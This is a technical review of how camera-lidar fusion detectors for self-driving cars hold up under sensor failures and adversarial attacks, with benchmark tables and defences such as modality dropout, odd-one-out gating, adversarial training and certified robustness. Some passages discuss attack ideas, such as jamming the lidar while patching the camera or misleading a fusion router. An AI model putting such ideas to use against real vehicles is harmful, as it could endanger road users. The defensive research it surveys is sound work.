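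The bound guarantees that changes below it are harmless, but larger ones may be harmless too. Its sensitivities are hard to compute, and detectors have many more layers after the point of fusion. The bounds for two sensors are also hard to compare, because a change in pixel values and a shift in metres have no common scale.

### Whether rebalancing helps

Rebalancing generally improves accuracy. When a network was learning faster from one input, Wu and colleagues added training steps that made it learn from the other. This raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 45.3% to 91.0%, but the gain on gestures was within the variation between runs. *CCF* trains on camera candidates, lidar candidates and both together in separate passes. It also hides some parts of the scene in the image and other parts in the lidar scan, so that the network can't rely on one sensor alone. This improved detection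 in rain, at night and in a different city.

Accuracy under attack is another matter. Yang and colleagues tested Gradient-Blending against optimised changes to both inputs at once:

| Dataset and inputs | Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds (images, sound) | ordinary | 0.643 | 0.268 |
| | Gradient-Blending | 0.704 | 0.344 |
| VGGSound (images, sound) | ordinary | 0.496 | 0.056 |
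| | Gradient-Blending | 0.529 | 0.174 |
| UCF101 (images, optical flow) | ordinary | 0.742 | 0.431 |
| | Gradient-Blending | 0.784 | 0.205 |

On UCF101, Gradient-Blending raised accuracy on clean data but more than halved accuracy under attack. Two other rebalancing methods also lowered accuracy under attack, to 0.377 and 0.292, with practically no gain on clean data.

A possible explanation, based on the bound, is that rebalancing moves protection from one sensor to the other. If rebalancing doubles the camera's weight in the example above and changes nothing else, the lead grows from 5 to 6, but the camera's cτ doubles from 8 to 16. The guarantee against camera attacks shrinks from 0.625 to 0.375, while the guarantee against lidar attacks grows from 2.5 to 3. To keep the camera's guarantee from shrinking, its margin would also have to triple.

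Yang and colleagues' own method targets the bound directly. It first enlarges the weakest margins, then chooses weights that increase the guaranteed distance. This raised accuracy under attack from 0.268 to 0.468 on Kinetics-Sounds, but only from 0.431 to 0.433 on UCF101. Even on Kinetics-Sounds, sound remained the much easier input to attack.

None of this work used driving data, and the methods built for driving aim to improve accuracy or handle bad weather. Cao, Jaber and colleagues, for example, mapped how reliable each sensor normally is at a given distance, direction and density of lidar points, and used the map to adjust the sensors' weights in four fusion detectors. This raised mAP by up to 1.3 points, and engineers can inspect the map before a car uses it, which they can't do with ordinary learned weights. But a patch on the back of a car doesn't change the car's distance, its direction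 or the number of lidar points on it, so the map would still mark the camera as reliable there.

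## Tests with failed or missing sensors

If camera and lidar are redundant, a vehicle should still detect objects when one fails. Researchers test this by blanking, cropping, delaying or degrading one sensor's recorded driving data and then running a detector on the result. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) proposes as a standard that when one sensor fails, a fusion network should do no worse than a detector trained on the other sensor alone.

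### Losing lidar and losing the cameras

Yu and colleagues based their faults on real driving data. In one scene, a lidar recorded many points on a white car and almost none on the black car beside it. To imitate dirty lenses, they sprayed mud on a transparent film, photographed it and pasted the spots onto recorded images. They applied one fault at a time. The scores below are mAP on nuScenes, on a scale of 100. A single-sensor detector keeps its normal score when the fault is in the other sensor.

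| Fault | TransFusion | MVX-Net | PointAugmenting | CenterPoint (lidar only) | DETR3D (camera only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 61.0 | 46.9 | 56.8 | 34.9 |
| No lidar points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.9 |
| Lidar covers only 120 degrees | 20.3 | 17.6 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 34.9 |
| Lidar frozen in half the frames | 33.4 | 35.2 | 25.3 | 26.1 | 34.9 |
| Only the front camera works | 64.4 | 17.5 | 31.6 | 56.8 | 3.3 |
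| Cameras frozen in half the frames | 65.9 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 56.8 | 17.3 |
| Mud on the lenses | 65.5 | 45.5 | 40.7 | 56.8 | 14.3 |
| Camera calibration wrong by up to 5 degrees | 66.5 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 56.8 | 24.2 |

Without lidar, the three fusion networks detected nothing, although all six cameras still worked. Limiting the lidar to a third of the full circle cut TransFusion's score to 30% of its original value, about what we would expect if the cameras contributed nothing outside the lidar's view.

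Losing camera input hardly affected TransFusion's performance, which Yu and colleagues attribute to how little the cameras had contributed. MVX-Net depended on both lidar and cameras. With only the front camera working, it scored 39 points lower than the lidar-only CenterPoint.

CenterPoint is a different network, so a fairer comparison uses one design throughout. The lidar-only version of BEVFusion-PKU scores 64.9. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) blanked all six cameras of the fusion version, and it scored 56.2, almost 9 points lower than the version built without cameras.

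Yu and colleagues also report that mud on the lenses does more harm than missing images, but their figures support this only for the loss of a single camera. With five of the six cameras gone, all three fusion networks did worse than with mud, so the results don't show that bad data are generally worse than none.

### Weather, noise and misalignment

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested 24 detectors against 27 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Fusion generally helped when only one sensor was affected. For example, random errors in the lidar coordinates lowered the mAP of CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, from 59.3 to 45.8 on nuScenes, but lowered that of BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, only from 68.5 to 60.6.

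Bad weather affects both sensors, and the results depended on the dataset. On KITTI, simulated fog lowered average precision for cars from 84.4 to 79.5 in the lidar-only network PV-RCNN, but from 85.9 to 44.6 in the fusion network Focals Conv. On nuScenes, the fusion network BEVFusion scored 54.1 in fog and the lidar-only CenterPoint scored 43.8. Dong and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on nuScenes cope better with bad weather because the dataset already contains some.

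They also found a trade-off between robustness to image noise and robustness to lidar distortion. Image noise reduced FUTR3D's mAP by 12.9% on average and TransFusion's by 2.5%. But when they introduced errors into the correction for lidar distortion caused by the car's own movement, FUTR3D scored 31.9 and TransFusion 9.0, less than CenterPoint's 11.0.

Severe weather can disable cameras and lidar at the same time. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) simulated snow that blurs the images, removes lidar points and adds false ones. At the highest of five severity levels, none of the 12 detectors they tested scored above 2.6. At the second highest, the lidar-only CenterPoint scored 11.9 and BEVFusion-MIT scored 7.0.

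*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared five deep-fusion networks under ten corruptions. It measured how much of each network's nuScenes detection score remained under corruption. The score combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. CMT kept the most on average (86.5%) and DeepInteraction the least (79.5%). DeepInteraction mixes the two sensors' features early and treats them equally, so errors in either can spread to the other. CMT keeps the two sets of features separate for longer and was trained partly on examples with a sensor missing.

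The benchmarks give conflicting results on calibration errors. TransFusion lost less than 1% of its mAP when Yu and colleagues rotated the cameras' calibration by up to 5 degrees, but 31% of its detection score in *MultiCorrupt*, where the errors were at most 3 degrees. This is probably because Yu and colleagues changed only the camera calibration, whereas *MultiCorrupt* lists misalignment among the disturbances to the lidar data. Rotating a point cloud by 3 degrees shifts a car that is 40 metres away by 2.1 metres, so a network that relies on lidar will put its box in the wrong place.

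Even errors that affect only the camera sharply reduce the accuracy of some designs. In Dong and colleagues' calibration test on KITTI, the score of Focals Conv, which attaches image features to individual lidar points, fell from 85.9 to 43.0. In their calibration test on nuScenes, BEVFusion's score fell by less than 0.1.

### Networks built to survive a missing sensor

TransFusion takes its initial candidate objects, called queries, from the lidar scan and then refines them with image features. Without lidar points, it has no queries to refine. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this dependence on lidar.

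*BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents the network that Cheng and colleagues call BEVFusion-PKU. Its camera branch projects image features onto a bird's-eye-view grid without using lidar, and later layers combine this grid with the one from the lidar branch. After training on simulated lidar faults, the network beat earlier methods by 15.7 to 28.9 points of mAP. But with ordinary training it scores 0.0 without lidar, just like TransFusion. The camera features still reach the later layers, but those layers were never trained without lidar features.

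**Modality dropout.** This method blanks one sensor in a random share of the training examples, so that the network has to learn to use the other. The network learns to tolerate only the losses it has practised. Zhang and colleagues varied the shares in their own network, Grace-BEV, always leaving half the examples intact:

| Examples without lidar | Examples without cameras | mAP, both sensors | mAP, no lidar | mAP, no cameras |
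|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

Dropout can also reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues added it to BEVFusion-MIT without other changes, mAP with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1. The score without cameras also fell, from 56.2 to 44.1, even though the training had included examples with no camera input.

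CMT labels each image and lidar feature with its position in space and puts them all in one list. Each query draws on this list through cross-attention, so if a sensor is missing, the query can still use the remaining features. CMT also uses modality dropout. MetaBEV uses similar queries for the cells of its bird's-eye-view grid.

**Normalised weights.** UniBEV converts the data from both sensors into the same kind of bird's-eye-view features and averages them with weights that add up to one in each channel. If a sensor is missing, the other can take the full weight, and the result stays on the scale that later layers were trained on.

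MoME, a network built by Park, Kim and colleagues, has three expert decoders that turn queries into boxes. One uses lidar features, one uses camera features and one uses both. A small network called a router uses the features near each query's position to compute a probability for each decoder, then sends the query only to the decoder with the highest probability. Because the router chooses a decoder separately for each query, MoME can use only the camera on one side of the car and both sensors on the other.

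Park, Kim and colleagues first trained the decoders on intact data, then froze them and trained the router with lidar blanked in a third of the examples and the cameras blanked in another third. When a sensor was blanked, the correct choice for the router was the decoder that did not use it. When they replaced the router with a rule that ran all the decoders and kept the most confident result, mAP with both sensors working fell to 33.4, because the decoders' confidence scores were not on a common scale.

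The table shows how much these designs have improved. The Grace-BEV figures are from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest are from Park, Kim and colleagues.

| Network | Both sensors | No lidar | Lidar covers 120 degrees | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU (2022) | 67.9 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 56.2 |
| MetaBEV (2023) | 68.0 | 39.0 | not reported | 63.6 |
| CMT (2023) | 70.3 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 61.7 |
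| UniBEV (2024) | 64.2 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 58.2 |
| MoME (2025) | 71.2 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| BEVFusion-PKU with Grace-BEV (2026) | 69.2 | 34.7 | 42.1 | 65.7 |

Networks designed for sensor loss typically no longer fail completely without lidar. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its detector keeps 67.3% of its mAP without lidar and 85.2% without cameras, compared with 60% and 89% for MoME. Accuracy without lidar is still far below accuracy with both sensors, but the same is true of detectors built without lidar.

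Grace-BEV roughly meets the standard that Yu and colleagues set. Built into BEVFusion-MIT, it scored 32.8 without lidar, compared with 32.6 for the camera-only detector its training started from. Built into BEVFusion-PKU, it scored 65.7 without cameras, compared with 64.9 for that network's lidar-only version.

Grace-BEV projects the image features onto the grid twice, once with guidance from lidar (A) and once without (B), and mixes the results:

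F = α · A + (1 − α) · B

The network computes α from the lidar features, and a further layer reweights the mixture together with the lidar features. Zhang and colleagues report that α averages 0.81 normally and about 0.49 without lidar. These figures are hard to reconcile with the network's score. An empty scan always produces the same lidar features, so α should be about 0.49 in every frame without lidar. Yet fixing α at 0.5 gave an mAP of only 24.1 without lidar, compared with 32.8 when the network computed it. There is clearer evidence that the training order helps. Zhang and colleagues trained the camera branch alone before combining it with lidar, and training everything together from the start gave an mAP of only 4.8 without lidar.

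Engineers can also add protection to an existing detector. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, correct the fused features just before the detector turns them into boxes. This improves mAP by a modest 4.4% in low light and 1.2% when cameras drop out.

### Why an attack differs from a failure

An attacked image can contribute evidence against an object that is there, which a blank image cannot do because it contributes no evidence. In the earlier pedestrian example, a patch lowered the fused feature from 1 to 0.1, whereas a failure that set the camera feature to 0 would lower it only to 0.7.

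Blank data are also easy to recognise. The share of queries that MoME's router sent to each decoder shows how much harder other faults are:

| Condition | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| No lidar | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| No cameras | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lidar covers 120 degrees | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Mud on the lenses | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Strong sunlight | 94% | 0% | 6% |
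| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |

When one sensor was blank, the router sent almost all queries to the decoder for the working sensor, as it had been trained to do. With mud on the camera lenses, it still sent 85% of queries to decoders that used the camera. An adversarial patch leaves most of the image normal and the lidar scan unchanged, so it probably wouldn't trigger a switch either, though Park, Kim and colleagues did not test one. An attacker could also target the router itself, because a pattern that made it send an object's query to the camera decoder would remove all lidar evidence for that object.

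Few studies measure both kinds of robustness in the same network. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* is an exception. It tests detectors separately under natural and adversarial conditions, and its attacks include patches that keep a consistent position in 3D space. A rough comparison across papers is also possible, because four of the networks that Cheng and colleagues attacked with patches appear in Park, Kim and colleagues' failure tests:

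| Network | mAP lost without cameras | Target's score lost to a patch on the target | mAP lost to a patch on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 8% | 89% | none |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 14% | 69% | 38% |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 17% | 76% | 57% |
| DeepInteraction | 23% | 83% | none |

TransFusion tolerated the loss of its cameras best, but the patch on the target lowered its score the most. DeepInteraction lost the most without cameras but was unaffected by the road patch. The table shows that a network can tolerate losing its cameras and still be easy to attack through them. It can't establish a general relationship between tolerating camera loss and resisting patches, because Cheng and colleagues tested each patch in only one scene and the trained versions of the networks may have differed between the papers.

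Other kinds of data give similar results. In Yang and colleagues' network for video with sound, an optimised attack on the sound did more harm than removing the sound. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) notes that earlier robustness experiments on such networks covered only faults like dropout and blur. In its own tests, an attack on one input could defeat standard fusion even when the other inputs contained enough information for the right answer.

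### Blinding and jamming

An attacker can also cause a sensor failure deliberately, by dazzling a camera or jamming a lidar. Jamming the lidar completely would leave an ordinary fusion network unable to detect any objects, and the attacker would not need to know the network's parameters. But a vehicle can easily detect an empty scan and stop, so this attack is better suited to halting a car than to making it hit something. Designs such as MoME limit the damage further by falling back on the cameras.

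Partial interference is harder to notice. An attacker might remove only the lidar points on one car, much as rain did to a black car that Yu and colleagues observed. They simulated this by removing the points from objects with a probability of one half, and TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 34.6, although the cameras still showed every object. Results for newer networks are difficult to interpret. Park, Kim and colleagues report a score of 63.2 for BEVFusion-MIT on this test, while Zhang and colleagues report 34.3. This may be because some researchers remove every point from half the objects and others remove half the points from every object, which is much less harmful.

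A dazzled camera produces a white or streaked image, whereas modality dropout simulates a dead camera with a black one. The closest condition in the router tests is strong sunlight, which the router treated as normal. The corruptions in the benchmark by Jin and colleagues are closer to deliberate interference.

An attacker could also jam the lidar and use an adversarial patch against the camera. With lidar gone, MoME sends 92% of its queries to the camera decoder, so no lidar data would contradict a patch that misleads the camera. Neither Park, Kim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this combination, and good scores with one blank sensor do not predict how a network would respond to it.

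## Training fusion networks to tolerate one corrupted input

Modality dropout prepares a network for a blank sensor, but to prepare it for an attack, engineers can train it on corrupted data or add a component that reduces the influence of a sensor that disagrees with the others. Both methods aim for single-source robustness, meaning the network still works when any one input is corrupted and the rest are intact.

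The designer doesn't know which sensor an attacker will choose, so the measure has to be a worst case over sensors. For a network f with k inputs, it is

R(f) = maxᵢ E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ εᵢ of L(f(x₁, …, xᵢ + δ, …, x_k), y) ]

where L is the network's error against the correct answer y, δ is the change to input i, εᵢ limits the size of that change, and E averages over scenes. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most harmful change, and the outer one picks the sensor through which attacks do the most harm. By the same logic, a detector with an average precision of 85 under camera attacks and 30 under lidar attacks counts as a 30. If the attacker can pick a different sensor in each scene, the outer maximum moves inside the average, and the result is at least as bad.

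### How two sensors should share the work

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, use a simple linear model to show that a network can be perfect on clean data and still depend too heavily on one sensor. The correct output is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

Only the first sensor measures z₁, only the second measures z₂, and both measure z₃. The model weights the two readings of z₃ by g₁ and g₂. Its output on clean data is exact whenever g₁ + g₂ = β₃, so the error on clean data is the same for every such split. But if noise of variance σ² affects every value from sensor 1, the expected squared error is σ²(β₁² + g₁²). If the noise affects sensor 2 instead, the error is σ²(β₂² + g₂²).

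Suppose β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2, β₃ = 3 and σ² = 1:

| Weights on the shared quantity | Error, clean data | Error, noise in sensor 1 | Error, noise in sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ = 0, g₂ = 3 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| g₁ = 1.5, g₂ = 1.5 | 0 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| g₁ = 2, g₂ = 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The last split has the smallest worst-case error. It takes more of the shared quantity from sensor 1 because the model already depends on sensor 2 for z₂. Training with noise in both sensors at once leads to the even split, which is worse here. No split can reduce the error for sensor 2 below 4, because sensor 1 contains no information about z₂.

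To apply this idea to deep networks, Kim and Ghosh add noise to one sensor at a time, calculate the network's error in each case, and update the network using only the largest error, which they call the MaxSSN ("maximum single source noise") loss. They alternate these updates with updates on clean data to preserve accuracy when no sensor is corrupted.

They also designed a new fusion layer. The detector AVOD normally averages image and lidar features in fixed pairs, even if the two features in a pair respond to different things. The new layer learns which features to mix. A penalty pushes most of the mixing weights towards zero, so a feature from one sensor can pass through nearly unmixed.

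They tested both methods on AVOD with cars from KITTI. The table gives average precision for 3D boxes, and "worst sensor" is the lower of the two scores with noise in one sensor:

| Fusion and training | Easy cars, clean | Easy cars, worst sensor | Moderate cars, clean | Moderate cars, worst sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, ordinary training | 76.4 | 47.4 | 72.7 | 41.8 |
| Averaging, noise in both sensors | 76.0 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 52.7 |
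| Averaging, MaxSSN | 76.3 | 71.7 | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| New layer, ordinary training | 77.8 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 54.0 |
| New layer, MaxSSN | 74.3 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 60.4 |

MaxSSN raised the worst-sensor score by more than 20 points. On clean data, it barely changed accuracy for cars that KITTI rates as easy or hard (hard cars went from 66.9 to 66.5), but accuracy for moderate cars fell by 5.6 points. The new layer helped by itself, but combining it with MaxSSN did no better than MaxSSN alone.

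These experiments used random noise and, in a second test, lower-resolution data, neither of which imitates an attacker. Random noise raises some features and lowers others, so much of its effect cancels out, while an attacker changes every value in the harmful direction. In a linear model with 10,000 equally weighted input values, an attacker who changes each value by σ causes an error 100 times the typical error from random noise of standard deviation σ. Kim and Ghosh extended their analysis to adversarial changes in an appendix, but did not test such changes on the detector.

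### Learning which input disagrees

Karren Yang, Wan-Yi Lin and colleagues did test them, in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. On KITTI, their detector draws 2D boxes using three inputs: a colour image, a depth map from lidar, and a depth map that another network estimates from a pair of camera images. It works as follows:

1. Three feature extractors, already trained on clean data, turn the inputs into features z₁, z₂ and z₃.
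2. An "odd-one-out" network compares the features and outputs four probabilities. Three are the probabilities that each input is the corrupted one, and the fourth is the probability that all are clean.
3. Four small fusion networks combine the features. Three of them each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses everything.
4. A gate adds up the four results, weighting each by the matching probability.

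In symbols, the fused feature is

z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄

where eᵢ is the result that leaves out input i (e₄ leaves out none) and oᵢ is the probability from the odd-one-out network. If that network gives the camera a 90% chance of being corrupted and a 10% chance to "all clean", nine-tenths of the fused feature comes from the two depth maps alone. The gate does this separately at each position in the image, so it can ignore the camera in one place and use it elsewhere.

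For each training example, the computer runs the clean data and then attacks each input in turn. It knows which input it attacked, so nobody has to label the examples. The feature extractors stay fixed, and training changes only about 3.3% of the detector's parameters. The table gives average precision for cars:

| Network | No attack | Image attacked | Lidar attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
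| Ordinary deep fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Kim and Ghosh's layer, trained on attacks | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Earlier gated fusion, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out gating | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Network built without the attacked input | not applicable | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The ordinary network nearly failed even though two of its three inputs were intact. The layer that had helped AVOD with noise gave very little protection here. Across cars, pedestrians and cyclists, odd-one-out gating beat the better of the two earlier methods by 19.7 to 48.2 points. For cars, it came within 5.4 points of a network that never received the attacked input.

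A control experiment confirms that the protection comes from identifying the attacked input. When Karren Yang and colleagues replaced the odd-one-out network's choice with a random one, average precision for cars under attack fell to between 1.1 and 17.9. The trained version identified the attacked input in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases and recognised clean data as clean in 96.2%. Comparing the boxes from each sensor's own detector, instead of the features, gave weaker protection, with average precision for cars between 77.6 and 83.1.

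The method depends on the inputs sharing information. The images, motion and sound used to recognise actions in kitchen videos overlap much less. On that task, the network identified attacked images only 73.4% of the time, and accuracy fell from 31.4% on clean data to 16.8% under attack.

These attacks were adaptive, computed with full knowledge of the gate, so the result is much stronger than one from an attack designed for an unprotected network. But the search for a harmful change ran for only ten steps in each attack, while the search for a printed patch typically takes thousands. All the attacks were digital, and each changed only one input.

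### When there are only two inputs

A car with one camera input and one lidar input cannot tell which is corrupted from their disagreement alone. Under the 2s + 1 rule from control theory, identifying s corrupted sources this way takes 2s + 1 sources, so identifying one takes three. Karren Yang and colleagues used three inputs in all their experiments.

Their third input on KITTI is a stereo depth map, which comes from cameras, normally including the one that supplies the colour image, so it doesn't add a third kind of sensor. A digital attack can change the colour image without changing the depth map, but a pattern on the street is visible to both cameras and could corrupt two of the three inputs. Radar would be a more independent third source, but because its returns are so sparse, they share less information with the image than a dense depth map does. The kitchen results suggest that this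 would make the corrupted input harder to identify.

The 2s + 1 rule allows for any false reading, but a small computed change may produce features that no ordinary scene would. A network with two inputs could therefore learn to recognise traces of an attack in one of them, without a third for comparison. An attacker who knows this can search for a change that misleads the detector without leaving those traces, so only an adaptive attack can test such a defence properly. Earlier frames may also provide evidence, since a car that was 20 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago is unlikely to have vanished.

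### Training on one sensor's attacks

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks computed during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway, so the corrupted sensor doesn't have to be identified. Wang and colleagues applied it to the early-fusion and deep-fusion versions of YOLOv4.

Training the early-fusion version on attacks that covered the whole image cut its mAP on clean Waymo data from 0.361 to 0.200, below the lidar-only detector's 0.238. The training also made it less robust to image attacks, except at strengths where every network did very badly. Its score dropped sharply under lidar attacks, which were not included in the training.

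Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to an attack that is too strong. After training, the deep-fusion version drew a box far larger than the car. Such a box contains the car but overlaps too little with the correct box to count as a match, and a planner could not use it to judge how much room there is to pass.

The comparison may also exaggerate the loss of robustness. Wang and colleagues compare mAP under attack, so a network that starts at 0.200 is 0.161 behind before the attack begins. Some of its apparent weakness to lidar attacks reflects lower accuracy on all data. Also comparing the share of pre-attack mAP that each network keeps would separate the two effects.

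Other choices of training attack did less damage:

- **Attacks only inside the boxes around cars.** These interfered less with ordinary accuracy. With lidar attacks, for example, the early-fusion version scored 0.338 on clean data after training on car boxes and 0.301 after training on the whole scan.
- **Attacks on lidar.** Training on these made early fusion more robust to attacks on the whole scan. But it usually weakened the networks against image attacks, and the untrained network was still the most robust to lidar attacks confined to cars.
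- **Attacks on both sensors together.** These made early fusion slightly more robust than no adversarial training when an attack covered one sensor's whole input. Deep fusion was still less robust to image attacks than before.

Clean accuracy fell less on KITTI. Whole-image training lowered the early-fusion score from 0.478 to 0.411, and joint training inside car boxes lowered it to 0.446. AVOD gained a little robustness in the sensor targeted in training and lost some in the other.

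The input most vulnerable to attack can also remain the most vulnerable after robust training. Yang and colleagues tried three common robust training methods on networks that classify videos from their images and sound. With all three, attacks on the sound still did more harm than attacks on the images.

### Training on an adversarial object

Tu and colleagues had much more success with adversarial training against their rooftop objects, which had defeated the deep-fusion network MMF. Because computing a new object for every training step would have taken too long, they kept one object and improved it five times for each update of the network, so that the attack and the defence developed together.

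On the XENITH dataset, this cut the attack's success rate from 49.76% to 14.97%. The rate fell further, to 10.82%, with feature denoising, which adds layers to the image branch that average each feature with similar features elsewhere in the image. Average precision on clean data fell only from 84.64 to 83.97. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from the image before detection, only lowered the attack's success rate to 49.60%. Tu and colleagues think this is because an adversarial object that has to work from many angles cannot rely on fine detail.

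With training and denoising, the share of vehicles that the adversarial object hid fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, below the 5.06% that an object of random shape and colour hid from the undefended network. False detections fell much less, from 11.77% to 7.53%, and stayed above the random object's 4.15%. Many of them come from the mismatch between image pixels and distant lidar points, which training does not correct. Tu and colleagues argue that the fusion step itself would have to account for 3D geometry and for when the lidar recorded each point.

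Several differences could explain why Tu and colleagues' training worked and Wang and colleagues' mostly didn't. The rooftop object had to work on every vehicle in the dataset and fit within a limited space, while Wang and colleagues' attack could compute a new change to every pixel of every image. A network therefore has far less to learn to resist the object. The better results from training inside car boxes support this explanation. The object also appeared in both sensors' data, so Tu and colleagues were training on a joint attack, and training on joint attacks worked better for Wang and colleagues too.

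The scores differ as well. Tu and colleagues counted lost vehicles and new false objects, while Wang and colleagues measured average precision over all objects in a scene. A fair comparison would require training one network on both kinds of attack and reporting both scores.

The 10.82% applies to the kind of object used in training, and Tu and colleagues warn that the protection may not extend to other attacks. They also don't say in the main text whether they computed a new object against each trained network. If they reused the object that had defeated the original network, an adaptive attacker would probably do better than 10.82%.

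### A guarantee based on votes

A defence that survives every attack tried so far may still fail against a new one. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the output. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such proof for networks with several inputs.

The method runs the network many times on small random samples of the data and takes the most common answer. Suppose an image and a depth map have 100 pixels each, and in each run the network classifies a spot as "road" or "not road" from 5 random image pixels and 2 random depth pixels. If 80% of all possible samples lead to "road" and 20% to "not road", the method's answer is "road".

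An attacker now changes 4 pixels in each input to any values. The chance that a sample contains none of the changed pixels is 0.812 for the image and 0.921 for the depth map, or 0.748 for both, so the attack affects 25.2% of the samples. If all of those votes switched from "road" to "not road", "road" would still win by 54.8% to 45.2%. If the attacker changes 5 pixels in each input, the attack affects 30.6% of the samples. In the worst case "road" then loses by 49.4% to 50.6%, so the certificate covers 4 changed pixels in each input but not 5.

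In general, if p_A is the winning answer's share of the votes, p_B the runner-up's share, and q the chance that a sample avoids every changed pixel, the answer is safe when

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q)

apart from a tiny rounding term. The proof places no limit on how much each pixel changes, and it covers attacks on both inputs at once. The designer can also take fewer pixels from the input that is easier to attack, which makes it less likely that a sample contains a changed one.

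*MMCert* applies this to finding the road surface in KITTI images. Each input has 465,750 pixels, and each sample contains 9,000 from the image and 1,000 from the depth map. The certificate is calculated from 100 votes, with an allowance for sampling error. With these settings, it can cover only about 20 changed pixels in each input. A patch one metre square, seen from 10 metres away by a nuScenes front camera, fills about 13,000 pixels, so a printed patch or an adversarial object is far outside the guarantee.

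Smaller samples would let the defence tolerate more corrupted pixels, but the network already receives only 2% of the image. That may be enough to recognise a road, but a pedestrian 20 metres away fills a rectangle of only about 97 by 29 pixels, and the sample would include about 54 of those, scattered across the rectangle.

### A guarantee for turning and moving a car

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies robustness to a different kind of change. The attacker can turn the car ahead by up to 30 degrees either way, or place it anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away. This alters thousands of pixels and lidar points, but the whole change can be described by one number, either the angle or the distance. A computer can therefore check a grid of closely spaced values and prove a limit on how much the network's output can vary between them.

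At each grid point, the method adds random noise to both inputs 1,000 times and takes the median of the detector's outputs. The noise smooths the detector's response, so a small further change cannot move the median far. Let M_C and M_L be the largest changes in the image and the lidar data between a grid point and the positions it has to cover, and σ_C and σ_L the noise levels. The median confidence at any position in between is then at least as high as a lower percentile at one of the grid points:

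lower percentile = Φ( −√( M_C²/σ_C² + M_L²/σ_L² ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the square root equals 1, this is the 16th percentile. The confidence is therefore certain to stay above a threshold of 0.8 if the 16th percentile is above 0.8 at every grid point. The noise levels can differ between the sensors, which suits inputs measured in different units.

The tests used 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change. The table gives the share of scenes with a guarantee over the full range. "Detected" means a confidence of at least 0.8, and "accurate box" means an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5:

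| Detector | Sensors | Turned: detected | Turned: accurate box | Moved: detected | Moved: accurate box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| Focals Conv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang, Li and colleagues conclude that fusion is more robust than a single sensor. CLOCs, which uses both a camera detector and a lidar detector, supports this best because it is the only model with some guarantee in every column. Focals Conv does not consistently support it, because it had no guarantee of detecting the moved car, while the camera-only MonoCon had one in 27.4% of scenes. SECOND's zeros for detection depend on the confidence threshold of 0.8. Its confidence fell below that when noise was added, but its boxes were guaranteed to be accurate in every scene for turns of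 up to 20 degrees.

The guarantees hold with 95% confidence. They depend on an assumption about how the data change between grid points, which Huang, Li and colleagues tested experimentally but did not prove. The guarantees are useful for safety in normal traffic because they cover an ordinary car in an unusual position, but they do not cover a patch on that car or an object on its roof.

The method could in principle handle any change that a few numbers describe, but describing an adversarial object takes far more. The rooftop objects that Tu and colleagues computed had 162 corners with three coordinates each, or 486 numbers, not counting colours. A grid with just two values for each number would have 2⁴⁸⁶ points.

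### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Many newer networks adjust how much weight they give each sensor, but their designers have mostly tested them against faults. The published tests of MoME (2025), Grace-BEV (2026) and the driving system by Tao and colleagues (2026) simulated failures or bad conditions, but none included an attacker trying to mislead the part that sets the weights.

A gate trained only for accuracy may give little protection. The depth-estimation network Cam&mmWave has a gate that controls how it combines radar depth with image features, but the network's error rose almost fivefold when Zhou and colleagues blurred the images. They recommend estimating each sensor's reliability separately and adapting the fusion to it, but they did not build or test such a defence.

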